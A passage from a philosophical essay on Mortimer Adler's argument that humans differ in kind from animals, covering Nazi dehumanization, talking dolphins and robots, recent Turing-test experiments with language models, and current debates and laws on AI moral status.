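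Adler listed mental disability among the conditions found only in humans, which hints at how he might have defended giving rights to people who lack the power those rights depend on. A child who can't talk may be disabled, while a dog that can't talk isn't, because we judge the child by what humans can normally do. This explains why her condition is a misfortune and why we should try to help, but not how she acquires rights that depend on a power she lacks. Humans can normally see, but that doesn't entitle a blind man to a driver's license.

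Singer has no such difficulty about her pain, which counts as much as anyone's. It is less clear whether he can say enough about her life, because he allows abilities to affect a life's value. But Adler was warning about a world in which the able dispose of the less able, and Adler's own account is least secure for the least able people. The danger is real. The prosecutors in the Einsatzgruppen case mentioned the insane among the victims and quoted the phrase "useless eaters".

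### Does believing in a difference in kind protect people?

Even if Adler's argument were sound, people who wanted to enslave or kill others could accept it and deny that their victims were persons. The Nazis often did something close to this. The prosecutors said Nazi doctrine ranked Slavs as inferior and Jews and Gypsies as "sub-human", and that it was "but an easy step" from there to exterminating people like vermin. Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland, wrote in his diary that he couldn't eliminate "all lice and Jews" in only a year. By the prosecutors' count, the four Einsatzgruppen, with no more than 3,000 men, killed at least a million people in about two years.

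Nazi ideologues used claims about differences in kind as well as in degree to degrade people. In an October 1934 speech reproduced by Alpha History, the Nazi official Walter Gross told German women that peoples differ "in the depths of their hearts and natures", and denied that climate or civilization had caused these differences. Others ranked their victims lower on the same scale. JTA's *Nazi Pseudo Scientist Finds Newest Missing Link in Jews* reported that German schools were teaching that non-Nordic traits were animal ones.

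Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, studied the mental states that Nazi propaganda attributed to Jews. In the years before the Holocaust, the propaganda increasingly denied them ordinary human experience. Once the killing had begun, it credited them with more capacity to plan and intend. That description fits a dangerous enemy but not lice, which nobody believes can plan.

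Adler could answer that the Nazis were wrong about who differs in kind from whom. He would be right, and his test makes the error easy to see, because the victims plainly used propositional speech. The killers depended on this when they told people to report for "resettlement", a lie that works only on someone who understands the sentence. But this answer again corrects the facts, which Adler had warned was not enough. His principle protects people only if those with power apply it honestly.

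Aristotle granted that slaves were human but still thought that some humans were natural slaves. Cicero said that there was no difference in kind among men, and St. Paul wrote that in Christ there was neither slave nor free. Yet, as Bird and Adler point out, neither Cicero nor Paul concluded that slavery should end. They presumably accepted it as necessary for civilization.

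## Talking animals, talking machines and the moral status of AI

Adler also asked what would happen if something other than a human learned to talk. He took dolphins and robots seriously as candidates, and drew on three authors who had thought about them.

John Lilly, an American neuroscientist, hoped to teach dolphins English or learn their language. Adler explained in Aspen that Lilly chose dolphins because their brains are almost as heavy as ours in proportion to their bodies, which isn't true even of apes. Adler (1966), in *The difference it makes, part 1*, quoted Lilly's prediction that dolphins would become a legal, ethical, moral and social problem once people could communicate with them. At the time, the law protected dolphins roughly as it did wild animals and pets. Lilly thought the problem would begin once dolphins could converse about as well as a person with a mild intellectual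 disability. By his comparison, they would then converse better than some humans whom the law already protected. If dolphins could converse as well as any normal human, he expected some people to demand legal protection for them and an end to experiments on them. Adler also cited a news report from Moscow that the Soviet government had just banned the killing of dolphins and that its fisheries minister had called them "marine brothers of man".

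The philosopher Michael Scriven asked whether a robot that could play Turing's game could also pass a test for consciousness. At first he was unsure, but in a postscript he said he was confident that engineers could build robots that would pass, because the robots would be conscious. He thought that if a robot is a person, it has moral rights and therefore political rights.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that to think of a creature as a person is to think of it as sharing a network of rights and duties with oneself. In his view, the widest community of persons to which each of us belongs includes "all those with whom we can enter into meaningful discourse". Adler remarked that this community could include a robot as well as a dolphin or a Martian.

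Adler concluded that Lilly, Scriven and Sellars all used the ability to converse as the test that separates persons from things. That fits Lilly but simplifies the views of Scriven and Sellars. Scriven still wanted to know whether his robot was conscious, even though it could already converse. The members of Sellars's community also think of themselves as members, which takes more than producing sentences.

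By the conversational test, a talking dolphin would be a person. Humans would no longer differ in kind from dolphins, but both would differ in kind from every animal that couldn't talk. The distinction between persons and things would remain, with more creatures counted as persons and no loss of dignity for anyone else. In 1966 Adler accepted that talking dolphins or robots would have dignity and that we would have obligations to them.

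### Free choice

Adler also described two stricter tests of personhood. In the theological tradition, a person must be made in the image of God, while Kant held that a person must have free choice. Adler thought a wholly material being would fail both.

In the first part of his 1966 lecture, Adler said that human dignity, and the duty to treat people as ends, would hold "even on this diminished view" of what a person is. But in *The difference it makes, part 2*, a later part of the lecture, broadcast separately, he agreed with Kant that this duty depends on people directing their own lives through free choice, as well as on their ability to converse. If wholly material beings can't have free choice, he took back much of what he had granted them.

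By the time he spoke in Aspen a year later, Adler had largely adopted the stricter test. He recalled the traditional view that a person needs free will, then said, as his own view, that we would have a factual basis for treating people equally as persons, and animals quite differently, only if the human difference turned out to be radical.

If a robot learns to converse, it becomes a person by the conversational test but not by the stricter one. Its success also shows that matter can think, so we lose our reason for believing that humans pass the stricter test.

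The argument then depends on whether free choice is impossible for a material being. Adler said in the lectures, without defending the view, that free choice involves a kind of causality that doesn't operate among physical bodies, and that moral responsibility needs more than freedom from outside constraint. Many philosophers think instead that people are responsible when they act for their own reasons and can respond to better ones, and a brain alone might be able to do that.

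The New York Review of Books objected to Adler's claim that a conversational machine would make the moral side of human life illusory. If the machine responded to praise and blame as people do, the reviewer wrote, it would be worth reminding it of its duties. Adler could answer that we also scold dogs, and that a reprimand can be useful without being deserved. But the reviewer's point works well for people. Someone who keeps a promise because a friend reminded her has understood the reminder and acted on it, whatever her mind is made of. It is hard to see why building a talking machine would make her promise an illusion.

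### Adler's prediction in 1985

In his essay *Computers and Robots*, first published in 1985, Adler (2014) welcomed machines that would take over drudgery and leave people more time for creative work. He thought machines should do whatever they can do. But he called artificial intelligence a threat because its makers wanted to match the whole of human thought. He asked what would become of our claim to rights that belong only to humans if its makers succeeded.

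It isn't obvious why those rights have to belong only to humans. Men didn't lose the vote when women gained it. In 1966 Adler allowed that robots might join us as persons, but in 1985 he described personhood as having both intellect and free will. If a machine showed that thought is wholly material, then on his view humans would lose their claim to free will, not just their exclusive hold on those rights.

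Adler expected the threat to fade because he didn't think any machine would pass the conversation test. He argued that the turns of a long conversation are unpredictable, and that nobody can program what is unpredictable. Programmers can make a computer behave randomly, but they also program the amount and kind of randomness.

Adler had already dealt with this argument in chapter 14 of the 1967 book, part of which his followers reprinted as *The Challenge to the Computer* (Adler, 2004). He distinguished programmed computers from what he called robots, which start with a little "infant programming" and learn the rest. Some critics thought it impossible to program a computer to use English. Adler replied that even if they were right, Turing's machine would be a robot that learned English. His 1985 argument is about programmed computers and gives no reason to think that a machine that learns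 will fail.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are much closer to Adler's robots. Nobody writes their replies in advance. The models learn to produce language from enormous amounts of text and from feedback on their answers. They don't learn as a child does, but Adler asked only for a machine that could do what people do in conversation, and pointed out that airplanes fly without working like birds.

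### The imitation game since 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had to decide within five minutes which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 of these games.

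All the models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with this persona as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people it competed against.

The five-minute games had a median of only eight messages. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added an experiment with 205 people and 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with a median of 44 messages per game. Interrogators still could not reliably identify the person when the machine was GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1.

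| System | Instructions | Length of game | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
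| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

ELIZA is a programmed computer in Adler's sense, and it did badly, as his 1985 argument predicts. The systems that did well had learned their English.

Turing's remark about five minutes and a 70% success rate was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, although people sometimes treat it as the pass mark for his test.

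Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it has less Finnish text to learn from and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona and set no time limit, so games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author 23 times and were right only twice.

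The Finnish experiment had only 36 judges, so it can't rule out that people have a modest ability to spot the machine. The judges also averaged only about five questions each, whereas Adler had an extended conversation in mind. A skeptic could still hope that experts with a whole day would do better.

A better reason for caution is that these games largely test style. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk 61% of the time but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They often judged by typos and slang, and one of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing something. The models' success is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence, but their failures are also less useful to Adler, because a model identified by knowing too much hasn't been shown to lack concepts.

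Adler's argument depends more on what a model can do with language than on whether it can pass for a teenager. Language models routinely discuss justice and infinity in complete sentences, which is what he said in 1975 a chimpanzee would have to do to refute him. A model trained only on text has never been shown a dog, so it has learned even the word "dog" through other words, the way a child learns "kindergarten".

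### What Adler would have to accept

In chapter 14, Adler wrote that if a robot could converse, we would be as justified in crediting it with conceptual thought as we are in crediting people with it. Because the robot would be wholly material, people wouldn't need anything non-material to think either. The natural conclusion, on Adler's premises, is that humans don't differ radically from the rest of nature.

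Adler could try to resist this with his rule of parsimony. Language models learn from sentences written by people who had concepts, so perhaps we can explain their fluency as imitation, without crediting them with concepts. This seems to me a better reply than any Adler gave, but it would seriously weaken his case that humans differ in kind from other animals. His main evidence was that humans converse, and conversation is poor evidence of concepts if a machine can converse without them.

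If Adler accepts that the machines think conceptually, his case about animals is largely unaffected. The experiments didn't test animals, and a computer's learning the word "justice" doesn't show that a chimpanzee could learn it. Humans would still have a power that other animals lack, although some machines would have it too. The experiments therefore count against a radical difference in kind, but they don't show that humans differ from animals only in degree.

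Some of Adler's readers miss this distinction. In *Does it matter whether conceptual thought is an immaterial power?*, an undated forum post, Painter explains that a machine that could converse would make the human difference superficial. He then says this would undermine the case for treating animals differently from humans, and the case against letting more intelligent people make servants of the less intelligent. In the 1966 lecture, Adler drew that conclusion only from a difference in degree, but Painter's reading is understandable given what Adler said in Aspen about needing a radical difference.

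OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the 15-minute experiment, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. If being able to converse makes something a person, as the conversational test implies, then OpenAI owned a person, rented out its services and retired it when a newer one was ready. Adler would have to say this was wrong in roughly the way slavery is.

Hardly anyone believes that conclusion, but disliking it isn't a good reason to reject it, as Adler would have said. Scriven's question about his robot gives a better reason. Conversation doesn't settle whether the machine is conscious, and if it isn't, it may not be possible to wrong it.

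### Current views of AI's moral status

Some people think no machine could ever have rights. In December 2009, First Things, an American religious magazine, published a reply to Peter Singer and Agata Sagan, who had argued that we should consider the feelings of conscious robots. According to the reply, robots aren't alive, any morality they showed would be programmed, and one can damage a robot but can't harm it, any more than one can harm a toaster. Wesley J. Smith, an American lawyer and prominent defender of human exceptionalism, also rejects rights for machines.

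The magazine's reply ends with a warning much like Adler's, that without a belief in human superiority we would endanger vulnerable people and lose the foundation for universal human rights. It doesn't mention him, and the resemblance isn't evidence that he influenced it. Adler was more open to being proved wrong, since he named an experiment that would count against him, whereas the reply dismisses anything a robot might do as mimicry.

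The Vatican reached a similar conclusion about machines in *Antiqua et nova*, its January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, but gave a different basis for human dignity. The note says that people have dignity because God created them in his image, whatever their abilities. An unborn child or an unconscious person therefore has the same dignity as anyone else. On this view, how well a machine converses has no bearing on human dignity. Adler thought that a machine that succeeded at conversation would undermine the belief that humans are made in God's image. He took that belief to require a non-material power of thought, and he thought such a machine would show that thought needs no such power. The Vatican's position protects people who can't speak, which Adler's didn't, but it offers little to someone who doesn't believe in God.

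*Artificial Dignity* (2022) objects to the imitation game itself, arguing that the idea of human beings behind it, as developed by advocates of strong AI, is dehumanizing. It prefers the less reductive philosophy of Michael Polanyi, who knew Turing in Manchester. Adler also worried about dignity, but he accepted the game as the deciding test of how humans differ from machines.

Others base a machine's moral status on something other than conversation. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of soon being conscious, or of being agents in a strong sense, able to set goals and act on reasons. They thought that either might be enough for a system to matter morally, and that companies should start preparing. A sentient machine, one able to feel pleasure or pain, would have a moral claim even if it couldn't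 converse.

It is difficult to test a language model for sentience by talking to it. The British philosopher Jonathan Birch has pointed out that such models learn from what people write about their feelings, so they can produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not they feel any. An animal that guards an injured leg, by contrast, didn't learn to do so from human writing. This is a problem for Adler's test, which treats what a machine says as the main evidence about what it is.

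In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, though it said it was very unsure whether the models had any moral status. The change gave some protection to any interests Claude might have, but it did not treat Claude as a person, since Anthropic still owned the models and sold access to them.

In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence and to animals. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying or owning property, and make people responsible for any harm the systems cause.

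Legal personhood isn't the same as personhood in Adler's sense. Corporations are legal persons, but nobody thinks that dissolving one is murder. A legislature can reasonably refuse to let a company blame its software for an accident, whether or not the software is sentient. But declaring a machine nonsentient doesn't make it so, and if a machine can suffer, hurting it does harm regardless of its legal status.
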